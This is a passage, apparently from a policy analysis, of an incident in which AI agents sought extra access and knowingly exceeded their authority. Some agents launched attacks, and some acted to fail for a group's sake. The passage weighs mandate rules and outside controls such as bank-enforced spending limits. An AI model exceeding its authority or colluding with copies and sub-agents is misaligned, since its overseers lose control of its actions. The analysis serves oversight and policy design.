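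The incident only partly fits the theory of convergence. The agents sought access that would help with their goal, but some also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, and some ended their own runs in the process. Someone who drafted a mandate with only an AI's desire to preserve itself in mind would not have predicted that. This is another reason for the mandate's limits to cover copies and sub-agents together, since each might be willing to fail for the group's sake.

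The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not question the main model involved, and they did not examine how its training had led to this behavior. The agents had also been assigned hacking work, so an attack was a more natural next step for them than it would be for a medical research system.

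A clearer rule might have helped, as the reminder did for the two Gemini models. But agents that already knew they were exceeding their authority went ahead, so the ministry would still need outside controls, such as a spending limit that the bank enforces.
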